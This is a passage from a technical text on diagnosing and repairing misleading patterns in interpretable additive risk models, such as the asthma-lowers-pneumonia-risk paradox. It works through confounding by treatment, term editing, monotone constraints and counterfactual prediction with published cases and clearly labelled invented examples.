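An auditor can find odd parts of a curve by searching for jumps and reversals, but the right response depends on the cause. Caruana and colleagues list five possibilities: overfitting, correlation with other features, interaction with other features, a link to something unmeasured, and a real phenomenon such as a change of insurance at retirement. In 2015 they could not tell which of these explained the details of their age curve.

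### A check for each cause

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overfitting | Refit the model on other samples | The pattern disappears |
| Correlated feature | Remove or add related features and refit | The pattern shrinks, grows or moves to another curve |
| Interaction | Compare death rates within subgroups, such as age bands | The pattern appears in only some of them |
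| Something unmeasured | Look up treatments and other missing facts in the original records | The pattern weakens or reverses among patients who received the same care |
| Real effect | Look for the pattern where doctors treat patients differently | The pattern persists there and survives the other checks |

Checking for overfitting first makes sense because people readily find explanations for noise. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop in risk above age 100 was probably overfitting. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggest instead that patients who reach 100 may get more aggressive care. Both explanations fit the curve, and only more data could distinguish between them.

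The asthma pattern only partly passes this check, because every model that learned it apparently used data from the same 14,199 patients. A stronger test would be to refit the model several times, leaving out a different group of the 78 hospitals each time. If the pattern were strongest in the hospitals that treated asthma most aggressively, that would also support the treatment explanation.

The data alone cannot determine the sign of the asthma term, because the model also includes the number of diseases a patient has. The list of variables that Cooper and colleagues published in 1997 shows that this number counts asthma and nine other conditions, each of which is also a separate feature. A modeler could therefore add 0.3 to the effect of every condition, subtract 0.3 from the count's curve for each disease counted, and leave every prediction unchanged.

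For example, Lengerich and colleagues estimate that asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, a change of −0.22 in log-odds. If the curve for the disease count rose by 0.30 (an invented figure) between zero and one, a patient whose only other disease was asthma would have a slightly higher predicted risk than a patient with none. An auditor should remove the count, refit the model and look at asthma again. The old asthma rule doesn't have this problem, because Caruana and colleagues describe it as comparing asthmatic patients with everyone else.

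There is little evidence about interactions. The 1997 logistic regression kept nine interactions, such as age with cancer, and none involved asthma. But the search covered only interactions among age, sex and the features already selected.

The same study did find signs of unmeasured variables. One of its methods, the PC algorithm, tests which features remain related after adjusting for others, then builds a diagram of direct influences to fit the results. Some of the diagrams indicated unmeasured variables, but Cooper and colleagues did not report which features were involved. They used the algorithm only to choose features for another model.

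Some questions need an answer from the people who made the records. For example, one of the suspicious terms is for "history of chest pain" in the 2015 paper, but the 1997 list has *pleuritic* chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that is itself a symptom of pneumonia. If both names describe the same column, as seems likely, the low risk may reflect the kind of pneumonia these patients had. Blood pressure is also listed as systolic in 1997 but diastolic in 2015. A reading of 80 is normal for diastolic pressure but dangerously low for systolic, so a wrong label would lead a doctor to misjudge the whole curve.

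### What supports the intensive-care explanation

The standard explanation is that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia to intensive care, and that this saved enough of them to bring their death rate below average. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for either claim and cite no clinical study of asthma and pneumonia. They could not have calculated the figures from their dataset, since none of its 46 features records a treatment or a stay in intensive care. The smaller Pittsburgh dataset did record some intensive-care admissions, but in their 2005 paper Cooper and colleagues did not compare asthmatic patients with others.

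Later writers have made the story sound more certain than it is. Weld and Bansal write that Caruana and colleagues "checked the data" before reaching their conclusion, but the 2015 paper describes no such check. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) states that asthmatic patients "were reliably treated faster and more aggressively", but its source for the story is the 2005 Pittsburgh paper, which does not contain the asthma rule. This may be partly because people consider a claim more likely to be true once someone has offered an explanation for it, a psychological finding that Weld and Bansal themselves mention.

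A clinical study that found fewer deaths among hospitalized asthmatic patients would show that the association exists elsewhere, but not why it exists. To test the explanation, researchers would need to know how ill each patient was on arrival and what care they then received.

### Rival explanations

Several other explanations would also produce a low death rate, and they have different consequences for a doctor deciding whom to send home.

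| Explanation | Why fewer asthmatic patients would die | Would their risk stay low at home? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive hospital care | Treatment saves patients who would otherwise have died | No |
| Earlier care-seeking | People used to watching their breathing get help sooner | Possibly, for those who do come early |
| Milder pneumonia | Asthma makes a mild infection feel serious enough for a hospital visit | Yes, if the infection is mild |
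| Existing medication | Drugs they already take for asthma also help against pneumonia | Possibly, if they keep taking them |
| Younger age | Asthmatic patients are younger on average | Yes, but because of their age |
| Selection by admission | Doctors admit asthmatic patients whose pneumonia they would otherwise treat at home | Yes for the mild cases, no for the severe ones |

Age is the easiest of these to assess. It could explain the old rule, which compared asthmatic patients with everyone else. It is a weaker explanation for the asthma term in the 2015 model, because that model adjusts for age.

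The dataset isn't enough to confirm or rule out most of the other explanations. It has no feature for how long a patient had been ill or which drugs they took at home. Its measures of severity are each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours, so they may partly reflect treatment.

Every patient in the larger dataset was in hospital, so doctors' decisions about whom to admit can affect the apparent link between asthma and survival. Suppose asthma has no effect on survival, and that 20% of patients with severe pneumonia and 2% of those with mild pneumonia die. Take 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without, with 300 severe cases in each group. Doctors admit every severe case, 80% of the mild cases with asthma and 20% of the mild cases without it. Among the admitted patients, 8.3% of those with asthma die, compared with 14.3% of those without it. Adjusting for severity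 would remove this difference, but only if the recorded features measured severity well.

The way staff coded the data could also contribute. Cooper and colleagues explain that the database records a condition as absent if the medical record doesn't mention it. A patient too ill to describe their medical history might therefore appear not to have asthma, which would make patients without asthma look sicker as a group. The database also counts patients transferred elsewhere as survivors. If hospitals transferred asthmatic patients more often, some of their deaths would be missing.

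The association is well supported in this dataset, though the size and sign of the additive model's term depend on the other features. Better or earlier care is a plausible cause, since doctors proposed it when they saw the rule. The specific claim about intensive care has the least support. Several causes may have acted together.

The right repair depends on what caused the pattern. If early arrival explained all of it, asthmatic patients who came early would be at lower risk, and a model adjusted to raise their predicted risk would cause unnecessary admissions. If aggressive care explained it, leaving the model alone would lead to deaths. The second mistake is worse, so until someone has checked the cause, a hospital has good reason not to let asthma count in favor of sending a patient home.

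### Asking clinicians before they see the answer

To guard against hindsight, Gennatas and colleagues asked clinicians to estimate risks without showing them the death rates.

The researchers first trained a rule-based model on the MIMIC-II intensive-care records. The method builds many small decision trees, turns each path through a tree into a rule, and keeps the rules that help most in a logistic regression. It produced 126 rules from 24,508 cases with 17 features. Each rule describes a group of patients by a few features, such as age and heart rate.

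Fifteen clinicians saw each group's typical values next to those of all patients and rated the group's risk on a five-point scale. This took them 41 minutes on average. The researchers then ranked the rules twice, by the clinicians' average rating and by the actual death rate, and investigated the rules whose two ranks differed most.

One group of patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures responsiveness, ranked 43 places lower for risk in the data than in the clinicians' ratings. This happened because the database routinely recorded the lowest possible score for patients with a breathing tube, whose responsiveness staff cannot assess. The team that maintains the database, MIMIC, confirmed this. In a newer version of the data, 28% of the 1,236 patients who had low scores without a breathing tube died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 patients with one.

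Intubation also explained a disagreement about the oxygen ratio, the measure of lung function whose missing values had been filled in with the average. The clinicians expected patients with a high ratio to do better than they did. About 60% of patients with a measured ratio were intubated, compared with 6% of those without a measurement. Among patients with a ratio above about 337, the death rate was 13% for those who were intubated and 4.6% for the others. The model was using the ratio largely as a sign of intubation, which the dataset did not record.

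The clinicians were sometimes wrong. They overestimated how much being over 80 adds to a patient's risk when the other measurements are fairly good, and they underestimated the danger of high blood urea nitrogen (BUN) and bilirubin. A large disagreement therefore helps show where to investigate, but it doesn't establish who is right.

Gennatas and colleagues also retrained the model without the rules that caused the most disagreement. Accuracy fell on held-out patients from the original dataset but rose on a recoded version of the same patients' records and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. Removing all but the 53 rules with the closest agreement lowered accuracy again. All the data came from one hospital, and Gennatas and colleagues write that choosing how many rules to drop requires a separate set of patients, ideally from another institution. This method can also remove true rules, such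 as those about BUN.

### Adding the treatment as a feature

If an unmeasured treatment causes the pattern, an obvious repair is to record the treatment and retrain the model. Weld and Bansal suggest adding a feature for whether a pulmonologist (a lung specialist) had recently seen the patient. They expect the retrained model to show that asthma by itself raises risk.

Whether that works depends on who received the treatment. The table shows the weight of asthma in a logistic regression for three versions of the invented hospital, with aggressive care as the added feature.

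| Version of the hospital | Asthma's weight without the care feature | Asthma's weight with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original: the 100 asthmatic patients who got ordinary care were as ill as the other 900, and 20% died | −0.58 | +0.70 |
| Doctors gave ordinary care only to the mildest asthma cases, and 8% died | −0.79 | −0.35 |
| As in the original, but 500 of the sickest patients without asthma also got aggressive care, and 40% of them died | −0.58 | −2.01 |

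In the original version, adding the feature turns the weight from negative to positive because the model can compare asthmatic patients on ordinary care with similar patients who don't have asthma. In the second version, the weight stays negative because asthmatic patients on ordinary care are too healthy for a fair comparison.

The third version is probably closest to real intensive care, which takes the sickest patients. Deaths among patients without asthma are unchanged overall, at 990 out of 9,000. But the model has only one weight for aggressive care, which is +1.69 because so many of the 500 died. The weight on asthma then has to be even more negative to fit the survival of asthmatic patients in aggressive care. A pairwise term for asthma and care would solve this problem, giving asthma a weight of +0.89 under ordinary care.

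If every asthmatic patient and nobody else had received aggressive care, the two features would be identical, and no method could separate their effects using those records.

Timing is another difficulty, because when a triage nurse uses the model, nobody has yet decided whether the patient will go to intensive care, so the new feature has no value. The nurse could enter "ordinary care" for everyone to estimate their risk without intensive care. That gives the right answer only if the model compares treated and untreated patients fairly, which is the central problem in estimating untreated risk. Entering the care that doctors plan to give would bring back the original error, since the model would predict a low risk for an asthmatic patient because of the intensive care they were about to receive.

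Weld and Bansal's feature, a past visit to a pulmonologist, avoids the timing problem because it is known when the patient arrives. But in the usual account, the care that saved asthmatic patients came after they arrived. A past visit would help only as far as it predicted that care, and the misleading association might move to the new feature. The model could learn that patients with a pulmonologist are at low risk, and the nurse might send them home.

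### Why an adjusted weight is not a causal effect

Even a positive weight on asthma would not necessarily measure how much asthma raises the risk of death. Medical papers often list the adjusted weights of all their features in a second table, and readers may take each weight as that feature's effect. The epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this mistake the "Table 2 fallacy" in 2013.

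The mistake arises because the effect of aggressive care and the total effect of asthma require different adjustments, so a single model cannot estimate both. To estimate the effect of aggressive care, a researcher should adjust for how ill patients were beforehand, including their blood oxygen. To estimate the total effect of asthma, the researcher should *not* adjust for blood oxygen, because asthma can harm patients by lowering it.

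In the next invented example, every patient receives the same care.

| Patients | Share with low oxygen | Deaths, normal oxygen | Deaths, low oxygen | Deaths overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No asthma | 25% | 8% | 24% | 12% |
| Asthma | 50% | 7% | 20% | 13.5% |

Asthmatic patients die more often overall because they are twice as likely as other patients to have low oxygen. But at either oxygen level, they die less often than other patients. A logistic regression gives asthma a weight of about +0.13 when it is the only input and about −0.2 when oxygen is also included.

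The asthma term in the 2015 model could be negative partly for this reason, because the model also includes blood oxygen, breathing rate and wheezing. The predictions would still be reasonable, since the oxygen curve would add risk for an asthmatic patient with low oxygen. An auditor who changed the asthma term to match the disease's total effect would count part of that effect twice.

### Measuring which features distort a treatment comparison

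When the records do include the treatment, software can help show which confounders make treated and untreated patients hard to compare. A confounder is a feature that affects both who gets a treatment and how they fare. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding them.

The method starts from the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients who share some set of features S. It then subtracts the estimated effect of treatment for the same patients after adjusting for *all* the recorded features:

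bias(S) = observed difference given S − fully adjusted effect given S

The software calculates how much adding a feature to the set changes this bias, then averages the change over the possible sets using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The features' shares add up to the bias of the unadjusted comparison. The researchers use a tabular foundation model to avoid retraining a model for each set.

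In simulated data with 17 features, the method ranked the five true confounders in the top five across ten repetitions. In an HIV trial that assigned treatments at random, it correctly gave every feature a value near zero. In records of a heart-monitoring procedure in intensive care, it identified a severity score as a confounder, which is plausible, and gave patient ID numbers a value near zero.

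The main limitation for an auditor is that the method treats the fully adjusted effect as the truth, so it assumes that the records contain every confounder. In the third version of the invented hospital, the death rate was 8 percentage points higher among patients in aggressive care than among the rest. Adjusting for asthma, the only recorded feature, widens the gap to 26 points. The method would therefore attribute a bias of −18 points to asthma and accept that aggressive care raises the risk of death by 26 points. But most of those deaths occurred because the 500 patients without asthma were already very ill, which the records do not show.

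The method also couldn't have tested the original explanation for the asthma pattern, because the pneumonia dataset doesn't record who went to intensive care. Someone would first have to recover that information from the hospitals' charts.

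## Deleting, redrawing or constraining a term

Once an auditor finds a pattern that would be dangerous to act on, someone has to change the model. In an additive model, they can edit one term and leave the others alone, or change the data or training rules and refit the whole model.

| Repair | What it does | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the term | Sets its scores to zero | The feature should not affect the decision, or nobody knows its real effect |
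| Redraw the term | Replaces its scores with chosen ones | A better estimate exists outside the model |
| Smooth a region | Draws a straight line across part of a curve | A bump or jump is noise |
| Level a region | Gives part of a curve the score of a neighboring value | Values there are rare or faulty, or treatment lowered their risk |
| Force a curve to rise or fall | Finds the closest curve that never turns back | The direction is certain and the reversals are noise |
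| Remove or constrain a feature and retrain | Refits every term | No other feature carries the same information |

### Deleting the asthma term

In the invented hospital, 6.5% of patients with asthma died, compared with 11% of the others, and 10% of patients had asthma. Suppose asthma is the model's only feature. The centered term is then −0.518 for patients with asthma and +0.058 for everyone else, and the intercept is −2.148. Deleting the term leaves only the intercept, so every patient gets the same prediction:

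1/(1 + e^2.148) = 10.45%

The edited model predicts 1,045 deaths, slightly fewer than the 1,055 in the records (a death rate of 10.55%), because deleting a centered term preserves the average log-odds but not exactly the average probability. Caruana and colleagues write that removing a centered term introduces no bias, which is nearly true here.

The larger problem is that asthmatic patients would have a 20% risk under ordinary care. If the hospital admits patients with a predicted risk above 15%, it would send asthmatic patients home under both the original model, which predicts 6.5%, and the edited model, which predicts 10.45%. Deleting the term closes less than a third of the gap between the observed risk and the risk under ordinary care. With the 10% threshold from the earlier example, the hospital would admit everyone under the edited model, but only because the average risk happens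 to be just above the threshold.

In a model with more features, deleting the asthma term gives an asthmatic patient about the same prediction as an otherwise similar patient without asthma. This protects asthmatic patients whose age or blood pressure already puts them near the threshold, but does little for those who otherwise look healthy.

Deletion is a good permanent repair for a feature that carries no useful information, such as a patient ID number. For asthma, it is better as a temporary measure. While researchers look for a better value for the asthma term, deleting it stops the model from treating asthma as a reason to send a patient home.

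### Choosing a new value

Caruana and colleagues also suggest redrawing the asthma graph so that the score for patients with asthma is positive, but they don't say how large it should be. In the invented hospital, a score of +0.1 would raise the prediction only to 11.4%. The score would have to be above +0.41 to pass the 15% threshold, and +0.762 to reach the correct 20%.

Reversing the sign of the asthma score, from −0.518 to +0.518, would give a predicted risk of 16.4%. That is high enough for admission, but there is no good reason to choose +0.518. The size of the original score depends partly on how well the hospital's treatment worked, so it can't show how dangerous asthma is without that treatment.

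The right value has to come from outside the fitted model. In the example, it comes from the 100 asthmatic patients who received ordinary care, 20 of whom died. Even if those patients were typical, 20 deaths in 100 are compatible with a true risk of about 13% to 29%. The corresponding scores run from +0.27 to +1.25, and with the lowest score, asthmatic patients would still be sent home.

Deleting the term is the weaker repair, but it scores better on the test data than redrawing the term correctly, and the original model scores better than both. The average log loss for asthmatic patients is 0.241 with the original model, 0.250 after deletion and 0.313 after the correct redrawing.

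### Smoothing, leveling and forcing a direction

Curves offer more choices than a yes-or-no term, because an editor can change one region and keep the rest. If an expert is sure that risk should never fall as a measurement rises, isotonic regression can find the closest curve that meets this condition. For bins with scores f₁, f₂, … and patient counts w₁, w₂, …, it chooses new scores g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ … that make this sum as small as possible:

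Σ wₖ(gₖ − fₖ)²

A common algorithm goes through the bins in order. Wherever a score is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of patients, and continues until no score is out of order. Suppose four bins have scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0 and contain 300, 200, 100 and 50 patients. The algorithm averages the middle two scores to 0.8, giving 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. The term's overall average stays the same because the scores of the 100 patients in the third bin rise by 0.2 and those of the 200 patients in the second bin fall by 0.1.

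This is reasonable if the dip is noise. If treatment caused the dip, the 0.9 was closer to the untreated risk, and the repair has moved more patients' predictions away from that risk than toward it.

The next table shows the effect of three repairs in the invented blood marker example from the discussion of treatment thresholds. Doctors treat everyone at level 5 or above, which sets those patients' risk at 12%. The marker is the model's only feature, and each of its six levels has the same number of patients.

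| Marker level | Untreated risk | Original curve | Straight line from 4 to 6 | Forced to rise | Leveled from 5 upward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 4.0 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 14.1% | 16% |
| 4.9 | 19.6% | 19.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 19.6% |
| 5.0 | 20% | 12% | 13.9% | 14.1% | 19.6% |
| 6.0 | 24% | 12% | 12% | 14.1% | 19.6% |
| 7.0 | 28% | 12% | 12% | 14.1% | 19.6% |

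The straight line and the forced rise both remove the suspicious jump, but they make the model worse for patients at 4.9, whose original prediction was correct. With an admission threshold of 15%, a hospital using either repair would send home everyone at 4.9 or above. Leveling doesn't change the correct part of the curve and gives the treated patients the score at 4.9. Their predictions are still too low, but much closer to correct.

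In InterpretML's *Monotone models*, an online discussion among users and developers of the software library that trains EBMs, a user pointed out that when a curve that should rise contains a large drop, a smoothing method can't determine which side of the drop to correct. The data don't show this either, so the editor needs to know what caused the drop. Making the edit is easy by comparison, and the official example in InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification* forces a trained model's age curve to rise with a single line of code.

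### Why retraining can bring the effect back

An alternative to editing a graph by hand, which may seem cleaner, is to remove asthma from the data and retrain the model. If the invented hospital recorded nothing else, the retrained model would predict 10.55% for everyone, about the same as after deleting the asthma term.

Now suppose the hospital also records inhaler prescriptions. The records list an inhaler for 900 of the 1,000 asthmatic patients and 100 of the 9,000 others, and having one makes no difference to survival. A logistic regression with both features gives asthma a weight of −0.58 and the inhaler a weight of 0. If someone removes asthma and retrains the model, the inhaler's weight becomes −0.50. The model now predicts a risk of 6.95% for the 900 asthmatic patients with inhalers, so the repair has barely changed their predictions. It has also made the fault harder to find, because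 no term is named "asthma" any more.

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) proves that when a linear model fits its training data with the smallest possible weights, removing one of two positively correlated misleading features can increase the weight on the other. In one example, the remaining weight rises from 2/3 to 1.

Editing without retraining avoids this shift, since the other terms stay fixed. But an EBM may already have split the effect between correlated features during training. If exactly the same patients had asthma and inhalers, each term might have a score of −0.259. Deleting only the asthma term would then raise the prediction for asthmatic patients from 6.5% to 8.3% and leave the rest of the effect in the inhaler term. An editor therefore has to check the graphs of related features before deleting anything. In the real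 pneumonia data, the number of diseases is one of these features, because it includes asthma.

The table compares the main repairs in the invented hospital, including the three that Caruana and colleagues list for the old neural network. Asthma is the only feature except where the table mentions inhalers.

| Repair | Predicted risk with asthma | Predicted risk without asthma |
| --- | --- | --- |
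| None | 6.5% | 11% |
| Delete the term | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Delete only the score for patients with asthma | 10.45% | 11% |
| Redraw the score for patients with asthma as +0.762 | 20% | 11% |
| Remove the asthma feature and retrain | 10.55% | 10.55% |
| The same, with inhalers on record | 6.95% with an inhaler, 10.95% without | 6.95% with an inhaler, 10.95% without |
| Remove asthmatic patients from the data and retrain | 11% | 11% |
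| Relabel asthmatic patients as deaths and retrain | Close to 100% | 11% |

Removing the asthmatic *patients* fixes the inhaler problem better than removing the asthma *feature*. The only inhaler users left in the data are the 100 without asthma, who die at the same rate as everyone else, so nothing in the data leads the model to give inhalers a negative weight. The model then predicts risk for asthmatic patients as if they didn't have asthma, which is still too low.

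### Constraints during training

A modeler can also retrain the model with a rule that a feature's curve may only rise or only fall. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) explains how several popular boosting programs do this. They reject tree splits that would break the rule, and they limit the values that a tree can assign to each side of a split.

For a yes-or-no feature, a rule of this kind achieves no more than deleting the term. The weight that best fits the invented records is negative, so if the rule forbids negative weights, the best allowed weight is exactly zero. The model then predicts 10.55% for everyone.

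Correlated features can also undo a constraint. In *Monotone models*, Caruana describes a dataset that contains two copies of one feature. If a modeler constrains only one copy, the algorithm can use the other to cancel the constraint's effect. The constrained feature's graph looks right, but the model's predictions don't follow the constraint. He adds that this happens with every learning method and is a practical problem because most large datasets contain strong correlations.

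InterpretML's developers therefore almost always recommend editing the curve after training, except in investigations or when the modeler is completely sure of the direction, as in some physical systems. In *Version 0.6.0*, the developer paulbkoch (2024) announced support for constraints during training but still preferred editing afterward. Some users disagreed. One objected that changing a curve after training only alters what the model has learned, and that users should deal with correlated features themselves. Another worked in a regulated field and needed every feature to follow a fixed direction. Caruana agreed that constraints during training were best for that case, since no unconstrained feature would be left to undo them.

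The accuracy lost by constraining a term varies. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* describes the evidence as sparse, with most studies covering one dataset or a few models. *dnamite* (2025), which presents software for another kind of additive model, reports little change in predictive performance after constraining several clinical features, including age. *ParamBoost* (2026) applied constraints to a model of how people choose between walking, cycling, driving and public transport. Its predictions worsened most when the researchers constrained whether the curves rise or fall without also constraining how they bend. With all the constraints applied, the curves made more sense and the predictions were only modestly worse.

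The *ParamBoost* study also shows that an expert's rule can be wrong. The researchers assumed every travel-time curve would bend the same way, but the data for bus and rail did not support this, so they reversed the rule for those two. In medicine, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses similar constraints to correct prostate cancer models that contradict clinical experience. If that experience reflects how patients fare under the usual treatment, a constraint based on it could preserve the error an auditor is trying to remove.

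### Pairwise terms that contain the feature

Deleting a feature's own graph does not remove the feature from the model if a pairwise term also uses it. In the earlier purification example, all the differences in risk were in the pairwise term for asthma and age. The asthma graph was flat, so deleting it would have changed nothing.

After purification, the asthma graph had values of −0.2 for patients with asthma and +0.2 for the others. The table shows the effect of then deleting only that graph, or deleting both it and the pairwise term.

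| Patients | Original total | Asthma graph deleted | Pairwise term deleted too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma, under 65 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| No asthma, under 65 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Asthma, 65 or over | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| No asthma, 65 or over | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

If the editor deletes only the asthma graph, asthma still lowers the predicted risk for younger patients. Asthma stops affecting the predictions only after the editor also deletes the pairwise term for asthma and age. Deleting that term before purification would remove the effect of age from the model as well.

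*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) extends this repair to models with interactions of any size. To remove a feature, the editor drops every term that contains it. If the terms follow a particular centering rule, the result equals the original model's prediction averaged over the feature's values in the whole population, with the other features held fixed. For asthma, each patient's new score is 10% of the score they would get with asthma plus 90% of the score they would get without it, whether or not they have it. The centering rule differs from purification when features are correlated, so an editor who wants this guarantee has to use the centering rule in that case.

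Pairwise terms can also undo the effect of editing a curve. Even if the age curve always rises, predicted risk can fall with age, because a pairwise term may fall faster than the curve rises. In the pneumonia model, the term for age and cancer already falls with age for cancer patients.

### GAM Changer

Editing a model once required writing code, which excluded most doctors. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit an additive model's graphs in a web browser. The paper's co-authors include Caruana, other EBM developers and two physicians.

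The user selects part of a graph and chooses a tool:

- move the selected scores up or down
- replace them with a straight line or a series of equal steps
- force them to rise or to fall, using isotonic regression
- level them to the score at the left or right edge, or to their average
- delete them, which sets them to zero

The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy and AUC for all the sample patients, for those in the selected region, or for a chosen group such as women. Another panel shows how the patients in the selected region differ from the rest, so users can see whom an edit will affect. The program saves every edit with a comment and can undo it. The user must confirm all the edits before saving the model.

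One of the researchers used it on the 2015 pneumonia model during a video call with a physician and two colleagues. They loaded 5,000 random patients from the training data. To remove the drop in risk above age 100, they gave the oldest patients the same score as those slightly younger. The edit affected 28 patients, disproportionately women. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two of the 5,000 patients. Both had survived, but the edited model classified them as deaths.

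Those two cases may not be mistakes. If aggressive care saved the patients, a high predicted risk could guide admission better than the original prediction. The check also used patients from the model's training data, so any change to a closely fitted curve was likely to make the results look slightly worse.

The team also drew a straight line from age 81 to 87, because the predicted probability of death rose by 4.89% between 86 and 87. This raised the predicted risk for patients just below the jump.

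They chose deletion for asthma, which raised the score for patients with asthma from −0.2 to 0, according to *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the prototype. This edit would raise a predicted risk of 10% to about 12%. The tool changes only the selected bar, so the positive score for patients without asthma is unchanged, and patients with asthma still have a slightly lower predicted risk than otherwise similar patients. Wang and colleagues call the edit conservative and write that further experiments are needed to see whether the score should be higher. They describe no edits to pairwise terms, although their settings allowed for ten.

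### A model of which children received treatment

In the other medical case, a physician on the team edited a model built on data from 26,564 children at a large hospital. The researchers present it as a model of the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its features were age, six vital signs, and 83 keywords, such as "fever", from the stated reason for each child's visit. Its AUC was 0.865 on held-out patients.

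| Feature | Pattern in the original model | Edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | Peak near 96°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F |
| Temperature | Dip from 103 to 104°F | Leveled |
| Temperature | Small dips from 104 to 105.5°F | Forced to rise |
| Breathing rate, relative to normal for age | Risk falls below −21 | Leveled |
| Breathing rate, relative to normal for age | Fluctuates above normal | Forced to rise from +7 to +40 |
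| Systolic blood pressure, relative to normal for age | Risk falls below −15 | Leveled at +0.38 |
| Systolic blood pressure, relative to normal for age | Fluctuates from +60 to +80 | Straight line |

Knowing the disease helped the physician choose isotonic regression for breathing rate. It removed the fluctuations but kept a plateau between +8 and +28, where many children have asthma or bronchiolitis and probably don't need treatment for sepsis. A straight line from +7 to +40 would also have removed the fluctuations, but it would have erased the plateau.

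Value judgments also shaped the edits. Blood pressure readings more than 20 below normal were probably errors, and only 19 of the 5,000 sample patients had them. The physician still gave these readings a high score, because missing a child with sepsis is worse than a false alarm. For the same reason, the team kept a sudden rise in risk for readings above +95, which were probably errors too. Wang and colleagues say they might edit in the opposite direction for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms the greater danger.

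The label is a more serious problem than any of these curves. The training label was 1 if a child *received treatment* for sepsis and 0 if not. A child whose sepsis the doctors missed therefore counts as a 0, and a child they treated as a precaution counts as a 1. The AUC of 0.865 measures how well the model ranks treated children above untreated ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the dip at 103–104°F may occur because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down, which delays treatment beyond the period the model covers. If so, the dip accurately predicts what doctors do. Leveling it makes sense for an alarm meant to alert doctors to sick children, but it moves that part of the curve away from what the model was trained to predict. The 83 keyword terms still follow past treatment decisions, so the edited score is partly a forecast of treatment and partly a physician's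 judgment about the disease.

Such a score might still be useful as an alarm, but it does not estimate a child's probability of having sepsis. As with the algorithm that predicted medical costs, editing individual terms cannot correct the wrong label. A better model would need a label for sepsis itself, from laboratory results or a later review of each case.

### An edited earthquake model

Hsiao and colleagues made much larger changes to their model of where an earthquake makes the ground spread sideways. The data came from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. The features were groundwater depth, strength of shaking, elevation, slope, and distance to the nearest river.

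Geotechnical engineers expect stronger shaking and shallower groundwater to make spreading more likely. The EBM had learned the reverse for some values of these inputs. It lowered the predicted risk where groundwater was less than 0.7 meters deep, but only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and two of them had spread. It also lowered the risk for a combination of shallow groundwater and strong shaking, based on 35 sites, two of which had spread. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, had kept those sites stable.

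They replaced three curves. For groundwater and shaking, they fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to the points on each original curve that agreed with engineering knowledge. An S-shaped curve did not fit the effect of distance to a river well, so they drew a single step by hand, reasoning that the riverbank matters only to ground close to it.

They also changed the three pairwise terms that combine these features. The software stores each term as a 30-by-30 grid of scores. For each grid, the researchers built a replacement by adding the two new curves and rescaling the sum to the original range. They replaced only the cells that differed from it by more than 40% of that range, which was about 12% of the cells in the grid for groundwater and shaking.

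| Result on held-out sites | Original model | Edited model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Precision (share of predicted spreading sites that spread) | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| False positives, as a share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| False negatives, as a share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edits corrected 56 predictions and introduced 109 new errors, 78 of them false alarms. Hsiao and colleagues call the loss of accuracy acceptable in return for a model that agrees with physics. At one strongly shaken site near a river, the term for those two features changed from −3.7 to +3.2. The original model had correctly predicted that the site would stay stable, and the edited model got it wrong. The researchers argue that the original prediction was right for the wrong reason.

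Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on where people will use the model. In the asthma case, the hospital's decision would remove the care that had kept patients alive. Giving an engineer a map, by contrast, doesn't change the soil, so if soil type kept those Christchurch sites stable in 2011, it will probably do so again, and the original model is the better guide there. The edited model might do better in a city with different soil, but Hsiao and colleagues tested both models only on sites from the same earthquake.

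The way the researchers rebuilt the pairwise terms may also have reduced accuracy somewhat. Each replacement score is the sum of two single-feature curves already in the model, so the model counts those effects twice in the replaced cells. The researchers also left the pairwise term for elevation and shaking unchanged, because elevation has no clear physical meaning in the model. That term had been the most important in the original model, and at some elevations it could still make the predicted risk fall as shaking gets stronger.

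## Estimating risk without the treatment

Redrawing terms by hand requires a number from outside the model for each term that treatment has distorted. The alternative is to fit the whole model to predict untreated risk from the start, meaning the risk under a stated treatment choice such as ordinary care. Statisticians call this counterfactual prediction because, for patients who received the treatment, the model has to predict what would have happened without it.

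### Three conditions

Write A = 1 for patients who received the treatment and A = 0 for the rest. Under three conditions, untreated risk equals something that anyone can calculate from the records:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, A = 0]

In words, the untreated risk of all patients with features X equals the death rate among those of them who went untreated. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, set out the conditions:

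1. The records contain every fact that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome ("exchangeability").
2. Patients of every kind had some chance of going untreated ("positivity").
3. The treatment is well defined, so that the recorded outcome of an untreated patient is the one that the treatment choice in question would produce ("consistency").

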